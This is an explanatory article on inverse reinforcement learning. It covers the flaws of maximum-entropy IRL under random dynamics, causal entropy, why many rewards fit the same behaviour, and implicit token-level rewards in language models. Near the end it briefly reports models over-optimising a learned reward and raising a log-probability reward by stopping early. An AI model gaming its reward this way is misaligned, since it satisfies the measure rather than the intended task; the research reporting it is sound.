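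A more restricted reward doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the observer knows that the agent cares only about the payoff and has to estimate a single weight θ on it, whose true value is 1. With a 0.6 chance of winning, the agent gambles 60% of the time and earns 0.24 per run on average. At θ = 1, the law gives an expected payoff of 1.60 per run, because it assigns far too much probability to wins. Matching the observed average therefore lowers θ to 0.02. If the chance of winning then rises to 0.9, the predicted gambling rate under this weight is 51%, while the agent actually gambles 83% of the time.

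The algorithm published in 2008 mixes the two models. Its backward pass uses the optimistic average, but its forward pass spreads visits according to the true transition probabilities. On the data with a 0.6 chance of winning, it would settle on a weight of 0.39 if it started from zero, which is closer to the true weight than an exact fit of the law would give. This mixture explains the wrong visit counts that Snoswell and colleagues found. They prove that the counts are wrong whenever the starting state and the dynamics are uniformly random and the states have different rewards. In that case the true dynamics spread visits evenly, while the law gives more visits to states with higher rewards.

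Their exact algorithm removes this inconsistency but keeps the law. They tested it on FrozenLake, a standard problem where an agent crosses a small grid of slippery ice, and measured how much value is lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. With 50 demonstrations, the loss was 55 for the exact algorithm and 634 for the 2008 one. Computing the law correctly therefore helped a lot here, but the loss levelled off above zero as they added demonstrations. They traced this to the demonstrator, which acted optimally but reached the goal in only about 82% of episodes. When they discarded the failed episodes, the loss fell to zero. A likely reason is the law's optimism. Under the law, a slip is partly chosen, so failures count as evidence that the agent did not much want to reach the goal.

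### Control as inference

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the same law by treating decision-making as probabilistic inference. Each step has a yes-or-no variable O, which marks the step as optimal and is true with probability exp(r(s,a)). (Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, which subtracting a constant can ensure.) Given that O was true at every step, Bayes' theorem implies that the probability of a path is proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and exp(total reward), which is the 2008 law.

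Learning that every step was optimal also changes the inferred odds of chance events. With 2 subtracted from all rewards in the gamble, O has probability 1 after a win and exp(-4) = 0.018 after a loss. If the agent gambled and O was true, the probability that it won is 98%, even though the coin is fair. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares this to a lottery. Someone planning how to act should not revise the odds of the lottery by assuming that they have won it.

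Levine describes the flaw as an assumption that the agent can control the dynamics as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true transition probabilities. Such an agent would remove the rare disasters that make an action risky. To correct this, Levine holds the dynamics fixed at their true values and varies only the policy. He chooses the path distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the 2008 distribution among those that a policy can produce. Both distributions contain the same transition probabilities, which cancel in the ratio and leave the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy to be maximised. The solution is therefore the soft-optimal policy, with E[V(s')] in place of log E[exp V(s')]. Statisticians call this approach structured variational inference. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) presents it as an alternative to Ziebart's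 earlier remedy for the same problem, which changed the definition of entropy.

### Causal entropy

The remedy starts from what an agent can know when it acts. The ordinary conditional probability of a sequence of actions A given a sequence of states S is a product of terms P(a_t | all states, earlier actions). Each action can therefore depend on states that come after it. Ziebart and colleagues replaced this in 2010 with the causally conditioned probability,

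P(A‖S) = Π P(a_t | states up to t, earlier actions),

in which an action can depend only on the past and present. This rules out an agent that gambles more often when it is about to win. In a Markov decision process, the terms reduce to the policy π_t(a|s), which may vary with the time t. The causal entropy is the expected value of -log P(A‖S), or

H(A‖S) = E[-Σ log π_t(a_t|s_t)],

which adds up the entropy of the policy in each state that the agent visits.

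Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole paths equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. Maximising it over policies would therefore give an agent a bonus for random outcomes, even if those outcomes had no effect on its reward. In the gamble, this bonus is log 2 and raises the predicted share of risky choices to two-thirds. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes removing this bonus as the purpose of causal entropy. The 2008 law has a related fault, but it favours the gamble only when the outcomes differ in value. With all rewards at zero, it correctly predicts 50%.

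Causal-entropy IRL looks for the policy with the greatest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's average feature counts f. The dynamics are given and cannot change. As before, a multiplier θ enforces the feature counts, and a multiplier μ for each state and time step makes the action probabilities add up to one. The function to maximise is

L = E[Σ (θ·φ(s_t,a_t) - log π_t(a_t|s_t))] - θ·f + Σ μ_t(s)(Σ π_t(a|s) - 1).

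Changing π_t(a|s) affects the current step and everything that follows from it. Let ρ_t(s) be the probability of reaching s at time t, and let F be the expected sum of later rewards θ·φ and later terms -log π, given s and a. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ρ_t(s) [θ·φ(s,a) + F - log π_t(a|s) - 1] + μ_t(s) = 0.

Define Q_t(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) + F. The remaining terms do not depend on the action, so log π_t(a|s) = Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s), where V_t(s) = log Σ exp Q_t(s,a), as for any soft-optimal policy.

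It remains to compute F without listing the future paths. In the next state s', the expected reward and entropy from then on is the average of Q_{t+1}(s',a') - log π_{t+1}(a'|s') over the agent's actions. This difference equals V_{t+1}(s') for every action, so F is just the average of V_{t+1}(s') over the true dynamics:

Q_t(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) + E[V_{t+1}(s')].

This is the soft Bellman recursion, and the resulting policy is soft-optimal. The recursion takes an ordinary average over next states because the agent cannot change the transition probabilities. A 2009 paper by Ziebart and colleagues on modelling human behaviour also puts an average over next states in the exponent, but it averages Z(s'), while the 2010 recursion averages log Z(s').

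The fitting procedure hardly changes. The backward pass uses the new recursion, the forward pass uses the true dynamics, and the gradient is still the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. Finding the best weights remains a convex problem. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) notes that maximising ordinary entropy over policies is not convex even in a Markov decision process, but maximising causal entropy has a convex formulation.

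Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the causal distribution minimises the worst-case prediction penalty when the observer predicts each action before seeing what follows. The 2008 approach has no such guarantee under random dynamics. In one experiment, they learned a cost function from five noisy flights of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. A controller optimised for the learned cost did better under the true cost than the demonstrations, while one based on maximum margin planning did poorly. This supports the new method over margin-based methods, but the experiment did not include the 2008 approach.

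### Agreement when nothing is random

If each action leads to a single next state, log E[exp V(s')] and E[V(s')] both equal V(s'), so the 2008 and 2010 models are identical, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes.

With random dynamics, multiplying the soft-optimal action probabilities along a path shows exactly where they part. Define the luck at each step as V(s') - E[V(s')], the amount by which the outcome beat expectations. From a fixed starting state s₀, a soft-optimal agent produces the path τ with probability

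P(τ) = Π T(s'|s,a) × exp(total reward of τ - total luck of τ - V(s₀)).

The 2008 law leaves out the luck. In the gamble, a win has a reward of 2 and a luck of 2, and subtracting the luck gives the correct probability, 0.5 × exp(2 - 2 - log 2) = 0.25. Some later methods for robots, such as guided cost learning (2016), estimate Z by sampling paths but keep the 2008 law. Gleave and Toyer point out that this law has a sound basis only for deterministic dynamics.

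### Ties that the correct likelihood leaves

Causal-entropy IRL recovers the weight on the payoff when that weight is all the observer has to estimate. With a 0.6 chance of winning, the agent gambles 60% of the time only if 0.4θ = 0.4, so θ = 1. The observer then correctly predicts that the agent will gamble 83% of the time when the chance of winning is 0.9, provided that the observer also has the right transition probabilities.

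With a separate reward for each outcome and a fair coin, however, the data show only that the average of the two risky rewards equals the safe one. If the safe reward is 0, the pairs (+2, -2), (+50, -50) and (0, 0) all fit perfectly. When the chance of winning rises to 0.9, the first pair predicts that the agent gambles 83% of the time, the second practically always, and the third half the time. An algorithm that starts with all rewards at zero stops immediately because the feature counts already match, and it returns the same useless reward that the 2008 law produced. The correct likelihood allows the true reward, which the 2008 law ruled out, but does not favor it over the others that fit.

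## Why do many rewards explain the same behaviour?

In almost every decision process, different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well, as with the gambler whose stakes could be 2 or 50. Rewards that lead to the same behaviour under one set of dynamics can lead to different behaviour under another. The learned reward therefore depends on the dynamics even when the observer has the right model of the agent and unlimited data from one environment.

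### Shaping terms that cancel

Engineers who design rewards, rather than infer them from behaviour, also found that different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. These additions can backfire. If a robot gains a point for every step towards its charging station and loses nothing for stepping away, it can collect points forever by walking in circles.

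Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, or potential, to each state, and add

γΦ(s') - Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s'. The optimal policy stays the same whatever Φ is. For the robot, Φ could be minus the distance to the charging station. Ignoring the discount, a step away then costs as much as a step closer earns.

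Potential shaping is safe because the added terms cancel. Along a path s₀, s₁, ..., sₙ, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) - Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) - Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) - Φ(s₂)] + ... = γⁿΦ(sₙ) - Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs, so they cancel. As the path grows longer, γⁿ shrinks to zero and only -Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode ends, the final state must have a potential of zero. The agent is already in s₀ when it makes its first choice, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. Course slides from Brown University (2024) note that without discounting, the terms around any closed loop add up to zero, so the agent gains nothing from them by walking in circles.

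*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) showed that the result also holds for soft-optimal agents. Suppose shaping lowers the value of every state s' by Φ(s'). The expected discounted value of the next state then falls by γE[Φ(s')], and the added γΦ(s') offsets this on average. The subtracted Φ(s) remains, so Q(s,a) falls by Φ(s) for every action. V(s) therefore also falls by Φ(s), as supposed. The advantage Q - V stays the same, and so do the action probabilities.

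*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any change other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number can alter the optimal policy, unless we assume more about the environment. For a soft-optimal agent with a fixed temperature, multiplying the rewards also changes behaviour. Doubling the commuter's rewards raises the share of mornings on the bridge from 65% to 78%.

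A designer can use this freedom to speed up learning without changing the goal, but an observer who infers a reward from behaviour cannot tell which potential, if any, that reward includes.

### All the rewards that fit one policy

The shaping theorem concerns changes that are safe in every environment. An observer with data from a single environment needs to know which rewards fit there, and Cao and colleagues found all of them for soft-optimal agents and rewards of the form r(s,a). Suppose the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor, the temperature λ and the policy π exactly. For any function v of the state, the reward

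r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) - γE[v(s')]

produces exactly the policy π, and v is its value function.

To check this, suppose that v is the agent's value function. Then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s')] = λ log π(a|s) + v(s).

The value that follows from this Q is

λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s),

because the action probabilities add up to one. So v satisfies the soft-optimal equations, and the resulting policy is exp((Q - v)/λ) = π.

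Those equations have only one solution, so the agent's value function can't be anything else.

No other reward of this form produces π, because any reward that does has a value function V, and rearranging λ log π = Q - V gives the formula with v = V.

The function v is thus the observer's guess at how good each state is, and the policy gives no information about it. An action can be attractive because it brings a reward now or because it leads to a better state, but the action probabilities depend only on the total of the two.

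Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, the reward is a table of nk numbers. The policy has only n(k - 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. One combination of them is harmless, since adding a constant c to v in every state adds (1 - γ)c to every reward.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a randomly generated problem with 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. The reward had 50 unknown values and the policy gave 40 independent constraints, leaving 10 degrees of freedom. They gave the algorithm the exact policy and dynamics, so there was no sampling error. It searched for a reward and a value function that reproduced the policy, taking 2,000 optimisation steps from each of six random starting points. The error in fitting the policy fell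 almost to zero, and the learned action probabilities differed from the true ones by only about 0.0001. Despite this close fit, the learned reward and value function differed clearly from the true ones.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result from finite states to continuous states and actions in tasks with a fixed number of steps. They prove that two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping, averaged over next states, plus arbitrary changes on a set of state-action pairs that the agent visits with probability zero.

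They also study how quickly causal-entropy IRL improves with more data when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of demonstrations. But their measure counts an error in the weights only to the extent that it changes the agent's behaviour. An error that amounts to potential shaping therefore counts as zero, and no number of demonstrations corrects it.

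A reward with few features may not allow such changes, which is why the observer could recover the weight on the gambler's payoff when it was the only unknown.

### Where the dynamics enter the formula

The transition probabilities appear in the last term of the formula, because

γE[v(s')] = γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s').

This term keeps the policy the same when the observer guesses v wrongly, and it does so only under the original T.

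The commuter's true values are -1 on a clear bridge, -4 in a jam, -2 on the ring road and -0.74 at home. With these values, the formula gives choosing the bridge a reward of log 0.65 - 0.74 + 1.17 = 0, as it should. Suppose an observer believes that the commuter enjoys jams and swaps two of the values, making a clear bridge worth -4 and a jam -1. These become the rewards of the two states, and the formula gives choosing the bridge a reward of 2.16. A commuter with these rewards would also take the bridge on exactly 65% of mornings.

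The 2.16 compensates for mornings that are clear nine times out of ten. When roadworks raise the chance of a jam to six in ten, the observer calculates a Q of 2.16 + 0.9 × (0.4 × -4 + 0.6 × -1) = 0.18 for the bridge and -1.8 for the ring road. The observer therefore predicts that the commuter will take the bridge on 88% of mornings. The commuter actually takes it on 33%, so this observer gets even the direction of the change wrong.

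A short calculation gives the size of the error in general. Let V be the demonstrator's real value function and let Φ = V - v. Subtracting the formula for the true reward from that for the learned reward leaves

learned reward - true reward = γE[Φ(s')] - Φ(s).

A wrong guess about v therefore has the same effect as potential shaping, with the next state's potential averaged over the old dynamics. Adamczyk and colleagues also note that the freedom to choose a potential is equivalent to the freedom to choose a value function.

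If the dynamics change to T', the shaping would cancel only if its average used T'. The learned reward still contains the average under T, so an agent that maximises it behaves as if the true reward had an extra term,

γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) - T'(s'|s,a)] Φ(s').

For the observer who believes in the jam-lover, Φ is 3 on a clear bridge and -3 in a jam, so the extra term for choosing the bridge is 0.9 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3) = 2.7. After the roadworks the ring road is actually better by 0.72, but the extra term makes the observer think the bridge is better by 2.7 - 0.72 = 1.98. The entangled reward of -1.3 for the bridge, jammed or not, belongs to the same family, with a Φ of 0.3 on a clear bridge and -2.7 in a jam. Its extra term is 1.35, which exactly offsets the effect of the roadworks, so the predicted share stays at 65%.

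The extra term is zero for any action whose outcomes have the same probabilities, or the same average potential, under T and T'. Otherwise it grows with both the change in the probabilities and the differences in Φ. The demonstrations don't limit these differences, so even a small change in the dynamics can cause a large error.

This is consistent with the shaping theorem, under which shaping is safe in every environment, because the theorem applies to a term that depends on the state the agent actually reaches. If the dynamics change, the agent reaches different states, the added terms change accordingly, and they still cancel. A reward of the form r(s,a), however, can include only the term's average over possible next states, which is computed from the old probabilities and stays fixed when the dynamics change.

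### Entangled and disentangled rewards

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced the usual terms for this problem in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics, if both rewards lead to the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. For soft-optimal agents, this means the two Q-functions may differ only by a function of the state, which does not affect the choice between actions. An entangled reward explains the demonstrations but leads to the wrong behaviour under some other dynamics in the set. Their main example of a heavily entangled reward is the advantage function, the member of Cao and colleagues' family with v = 0.

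Whether a reward counts as disentangled depends on which changes the observer cares about. The commuter's reward of -1.3 for the bridge fails when jams become more common. It still gives the right prediction if a closure diverts half of the ring-road drivers over the bridge and jams there stay as rare as before, because -1.3 is the correct average at those odds. The reward is therefore disentangled with respect to changes of this kind but entangled with respect to roadworks on the bridge. The definition also doesn't measure how badly a reward fails. A reward that leads to a slightly worse policy under one of the dynamics is classed with one that leads to a disastrous policy, and Fu and colleagues left a graded version to later work.

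They illustrate entanglement with a process that has three states. The agent starts in S, where action a leads to A and action b leads to B. From either state it returns to S and chooses again. There is no discounting. Returning from A has a true reward of +1 and returning from B has -1, so the best policy is to choose a every time. An observer could also explain this policy by attaching the rewards to the choice in S:

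| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action a in S | 0 | +1 |
| Action b in S | 0 | -1 |
| Return from A | +1 | 0 |
| Return from B | -1 | 0 |

The learned reward is the true reward shaped with potentials of 0 for S, 1 for A and -1 for B. Under both rewards, a round trip is worth 1 through A and -1 through B. A soft-optimal agent would therefore choose action a on 88% of trips under either reward, so no set of demonstrations could distinguish the two.

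Suppose the results of the two actions are swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A. Under the true reward, b is now the better choice. The learned reward still gives +1 for a and nothing for the return, so an agent that maximises it keeps going to B and loses one point of true reward on each trip.

The agent fails because the learned reward attaches the shaping to the action. If the reward instead gave +1 for arriving in A and -1 for arriving in B, it would fit the same demonstrations, and after the swap the agent would correctly choose b. By the shaping theorem, a reward that depends on the next state and differs from the true one only by potential shaping keeps the same optimal policies under all dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Fu and colleagues word their warning as if any shaped reward could fail under new dynamics, including this kind, but both of their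 examples of failure use rewards that depend only on the state and action.

### A fuller catalogue

Letting the reward depend on the next state introduces another kind of ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogue the changes to a reward r(s,a,s') that leave various kinds of data unchanged. One such change, redistribution, raises the reward for some outcomes of an action and lowers it for others while keeping the average under the transition probabilities T the same. For example, changing the payoffs of an even-odds gamble from +2 and -2 to +50 and -50 keeps the average at zero.

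Skalse and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping and redistribution. The same is true of the per-action model, in which the agent's choices depend on the value of acting optimally afterwards. Adamczyk and colleagues state that only potential shaping leaves a soft-optimal policy unchanged. That is correct if we consider only each reward's average over next states, but not for rewards that depend on the next state itself, as the gamble shows.

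More rewards fit the behaviour of a strictly optimal demonstrator, because its policy stays the same under any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal in every state, even if the change alters how much better those actions are than the others. This extends Ng and Russell's set of fitting rewards to include rewards that depend on actions and next states.

Finally, observers usually have trajectories rather than the policy, and trajectories contain no information about transitions that the agent cannot reach, so the rewards of those transitions can take any value. The table lists these changes to the reward and their effect on behaviour before and after the dynamics change.

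| Change to the reward | Soft-optimal behaviour in the observed environment | Strictly optimal behaviour in the observed environment | Under new dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping that uses the actual next state | Same | Same | Harmless |
| Redistribution among an action's outcomes | Same | Same | Harmful if the outcomes' probabilities change |
| Multiplication by a positive number | Different | Same | Harmless for a strict maximiser |
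| Any other change that keeps the same actions optimal | Different | Same | Often harmful |
| Changes to unreachable transitions | Same | Same | Harmful if they become reachable |

When the dynamics change, redistribution can make a learned reward arbitrarily wrong about any action whose outcome probabilities change. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward, any two sets of dynamics and any choice of average rewards for these actions, some learned reward has exactly those averages under the new dynamics and still fits all the data from the old environment.

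In the gamble, with rewards of w for winning and -w for losing, the average reward at even odds is zero for every w. When the chance of winning is 0.9, the average is 0.8w, which can be any number depending on w. In general, the learned reward has to satisfy two linear equations for each action, one for its average under the old probabilities and one for its average under the new. Two different lists of probabilities are never multiples of each other, because each adds up to one, so both equations can always hold.

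Skalse and colleagues conclude that data of this kind are too ambiguous to guarantee that a reward will transfer. The same holds for anything that can be calculated from a Q-function, including the policy and the trajectories it produces. This is a worst-case result, since it shows that a bad reward fits the data but not that an algorithm will return it. The reward an algorithm returns, out of those that fit, depends on its starting point and built-in biases. On the other hand, the analysis assumes that the demonstrator behaves exactly as modelled, and Skalse and colleagues note that people rarely do.

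The result is this strong only because the reward can vary with the next state. A reward of the form r(s,a) can't be redistributed among next states, so the errors under new dynamics all come from the single function Φ. In the problem with 10 states and 5 actions, Φ would have only 10 free values with which to distort 50 rewards, so the errors could not all be independent. But restricting the reward to this form also rules out harmless next-state shaping and leaves only the averaged version, which contains T. The jam-lover's reward and the learned reward in the three-state example both have the form r(s,a).

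## Does maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning mistake long-term value for reward?

Some versions of MaxEnt IRL confuse an action's immediate reward with its long-term value, but the original version does not do so in deterministic environments. This confusion is a common explanation for entangled rewards. Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) argue in *Deep PQR* that the method treats the Q-function as the reward, and Cao and colleagues argue that it tacitly assumes a short-sighted demonstrator. Either mistake would put the dynamics into the reward, because an action's Q-value includes the average value of the states it leads to.

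### Two arguments from the likelihood

Geng and colleagues compare two formulas for the probability of the demonstrations. For a soft-optimal agent, each action contributes a factor π(a|s), which is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). In MaxEnt IRL, as they write it, each action contributes exp(r(s,a)). Because this formula has r in place of Q, fitting it to a soft-optimal agent would return Q. The formulas agree if the discount factor γ is 0, because an agent that ignores the future has Q = r. Geng and colleagues therefore estimate Q first, then subtract the value of the future.

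They call the problem "environment entanglement" and credit it to Fu and colleagues, who used "entangled" slightly differently, for rewards that explain the demonstrations correctly but include shaping tied to the old dynamics. The name also suits the rewards that the 2008 law produces when it treats chance events as partly chosen. A better likelihood can correct that error and keep an observer from mistaking Q for the reward, but it can't remove the shaping.

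Cao and colleagues start from the 2008 law, including its transition probabilities, and compare it with the path distribution of a soft-optimal agent. The transition probabilities appear in both, which leaves exp(r(s,a)) on one side and π(a|s) on the other. At a temperature of 1, the agent's policy is

π(a|s) = exp(r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] - V(s)),

so the two sides match if V is the same in every state. An agent with such a value function has no reason to prefer one next state to another, and Cao and colleagues call it myopic. They don't regard the assumption as an error in fitting the data, since a constant is one of the many value functions that fit.

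### One constant for the whole path

Both arguments match the formulas one action at a time. But MaxEnt IRL multiplies the factors along a whole path and divides the product by a single constant, Z, instead of turning each factor into a probability. The individual factors can therefore differ from the agent's action probabilities even when both give each path the same probability.

Gleave and Toyer proved that the products agree in a deterministic environment, because Z accounts for the future. Cao and colleagues accept this in their appendix.

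In the three-path example, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, which has two exits. With all rewards at zero, a short-sighted agent would choose a and b equally often, but MaxEnt IRL predicts b two-thirds of the time. The preference for b comes entirely from the value of having two exits.

The learned rewards differ too. If the demonstrator reaches A on 60% of runs, a short-sighted observer learns a reward of 0.41 for A, as the per-action model did. MaxEnt IRL returns 1.10, which is correct for a soft-optimal demonstrator who cares only about reaching A. The 0.41 is the difference between the Q-values of a (1.10) and b (0.69), so here the short-sighted observer has mistaken long-term value for reward. If B then gains eight more exits, the demonstrator will reach A on 3/13 = 23% of runs, as an observer with the reward of 1.10 predicts, while the short-sighted observer still predicts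 60%.

### Where the claim holds

Methods that normalise over actions at each step do learn long-term value instead of reward. They fit a function f(s,a) so that exp(f(s,a)), divided by its sum over the actions in s, equals the demonstrator's action probability. The best f is the long-term value Q(s,a) plus any function of the state, since adding the same number to f for every action in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged.

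An observer who takes Q for the reward and then plans ahead counts future value twice. In the example, Q is 1.10 for a, 0.69 for b and 0 for each exit. A soft-optimal agent given these numbers as rewards would get 0.69 for choosing b, then another 0.69 (log 2) from the choice of exits. It would reach A on only 43% of runs, so Q is the wrong reward even in the environment where the observer collected the data.

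Subtracting V(s) from Q gives the advantage, log π(a|s), which does fit the demonstrations when used as the reward. In the example, the advantage is log 0.6 = -0.51 for a, log 0.4 = -0.92 for b and log 0.5 = -0.69 for each exit. The advantages along a path add up to the log of the path's probability, so Z = 1 and the likelihood is exactly as high as with a reward of 1.10 for reaching A.

Some algorithms learn log π as the reward. Fu and colleagues show that the simplest form of AIRL does so if its training succeeds. Cao and colleagues find the same when an observer fits the 2008 law to a soft-optimal agent with a separate reward for every state, action and time step. The learned reward is then the agent's advantage, which reproduces its behaviour exactly, even with random dynamics. They add that the advantage equals the true reward only if all states at a given time step have the same value.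 The myopic reading therefore describes the 2008 law well when chance matters and the reward can take any form.

In a deterministic environment, log π is one of many rewards that fit, and an algorithm may return another. Suppose the observer gives each of the four actions in the example its own reward and maximizes the likelihood by gradient ascent, starting with every reward at zero. The resulting rewards are 0.44 for a, -0.44 for b and -0.22 for each exit. They are neither Q nor log π, but they also give A a probability of 60%.

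### Swapping the two actions

These rewards lead to different behavior if we swap the effects of the actions in S, so that a leads to B and b leads to A. The table gives the share of runs in which a soft-optimal agent reaches A under each reward.

| Reward | Original environment | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 for reaching A (true) | 60% | 60% |
| log π for each action | 60% | 40% |
| Separate action rewards, fitted from zero | 60% | 21% |
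| Q for each action | 43% | 25% |

Reaching A is still better under the true reward, so an agent that uses it now takes b, which leads there. An agent that uses log π as its reward still takes a on 60% of runs, even though a now leads to B.

The same thing happens under any change of dynamics. In Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit, the transition probabilities appear only in the average of v(s'). Setting v = 0 gives the reward log π and removes that average, so an agent with this reward repeats the old action probabilities wherever its actions now lead. For the commuter, the predicted share of mornings that start on the bridge under log π is 65% both before and after the roadworks.

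Learning log π as a reward therefore amounts to behavioural cloning. The observer copies the policy and gains none of the transfer that motivates IRL. Fu and colleagues found in their experiments that such rewards often just encouraged the agent to mimic the demonstrator.

### Log-ratios as rewards in language models

Researchers now use much the same formula to find rewards in language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process without a reward. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is", the next state is certain to be "The color of the sky is".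 The reward is missing because qualities such as helpfulness are hard to write as a formula. Developers infer it from people's judgements, which Sun and van der Schaar count as IRL.

One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. It doesn't fit a separate reward model, but Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that it implicitly defines a reward for every token. In their derivation, the model maximises reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for departing from a reference policy π_ref, which is often the model before preference training. The soft-optimal equations then give

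β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).

The left side is again log π, now relative to the reference model. The right side is the reward plus an undiscounted shaping term whose potential is the value function.

Suppose β = 1 and the reference model chooses between X and Y with equal probability at each of two steps. A response earns a reward of 2 if it is X followed by Y, and zero otherwise. The prompt has a value of 0.95, and choosing X raises this to 1.43. X therefore has an implicit reward of 1.43 - 0.95 = 0.48, although its true reward is zero, and the Y that follows has 2 - 1.43 = 0.57. The log-ratio assigns part of the final reward to the earlier token that made it possible.

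This mixing of reward and value doesn't affect the comparisons DPO trains on. Over a whole response, the log-ratios add up to the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so its value cancels when DPO compares them. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with the standard model of preferences has an equivalent in this log-ratio form. But the comparisons reveal only differences in total reward, not how the reward is spread over the tokens.

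The level of the implicit reward also means little. Averaged over responses from the reference model, it equals -β times the KL divergence between the reference model and the trained model, so it starts at zero and must fall as the trained model moves away from the reference. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, and the implicit reward of those responses then falls during DPO even as its gap over that of the rejected responses widens.

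Rafailov and colleagues examined the implicit reward for individual tokens in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained to summarise Reddit posts. They changed a correct summary of a salary negotiation to mention an offer of 250k instead of 38k and a management job instead of an entry-level one. The implicit reward changed mainly at the incorrect words. This result is encouraging but rests on a few examples. They also used the model's probabilities to search for better summaries. Keeping five candidate continuations at each step raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell, which they interpret as over-optimisation of the learned reward.

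### Reading a reward out of any language model

Rafailov and colleagues go further and show that any language model's logits, the scores it converts into token probabilities, are the optimal Q-function for some reward. This holds even for a model with random weights, so it isn't evidence that training has taught the model a goal. As with Q-values, adding the same number to all the logits at one point in the text leaves the token probabilities unchanged but changes the implied rewards.

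Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that language models already contain a useful reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, explains how to extract it by treating the logits as Q and subtracting the value of the next state, which gives r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s'). The survey notes that the result can take a form equivalent to log π. It also lists the assumption that token transitions are deterministic, which is safe while the model generates text without outside input, and the assumption that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations, which is doubtful for text collected from the internet.

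*LC-ERD* (2026) builds on the same identity and concludes that training on text gives a model an implicit reward for the logical consistency of its data. This conclusion is stronger than the mathematics supports, because although fitting the text and solving the IRL problem give the same probabilities, a reward derived from those probabilities favours whatever was common in the text, whether or not it was logical. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the link between policy and value more cautiously, to motivate a search inside models for neurons that predict whether an answer will be correct. It states explicitly that its arguments for expecting such neurons are not a proof.

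Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested whether a reward of this kind can improve a model. They fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 example responses, then trained them further on a reward derived from the fine-tuned model itself. Using log π alone as the reward did not work. The resulting models won only 40 to 51% of comparisons against the fine-tuned models on three benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. Log-probabilities are never positive, so without an entropy bonus every extra token lowers the total, and the model can increase its reward by stopping early.

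Subtracting the log-probabilities of a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning from those of the final model raised the win rates to between 55 and 67%. This difference is positive for tokens that became more likely in the second half of fine-tuning, so maximising it pushes the model further in the same direction. The gains show that the extra push is useful, but they could occur even if the people or models who wrote the examples were not maximising this reward.

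### When the dynamics only append a token

The swap that made log π fail in the three-path example can't happen when a model writes text on its own, because choosing "blue" always appends "blue". The shaping in a log-ratio depends on where each token leads, which never changes, so the shaping stays harmless. Each choice also has only one outcome, so luck has no effect.

However, the prompts and responses can change. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared log-ratio rewards with explicit ones, which a small added layer computes from the model's internal representation of the text. They trained both kinds on the same preferences, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The log-ratio rewards were less accurate when the test responses were paraphrases or translations, but as accurate or more so on new subjects such as mathematics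 and code.

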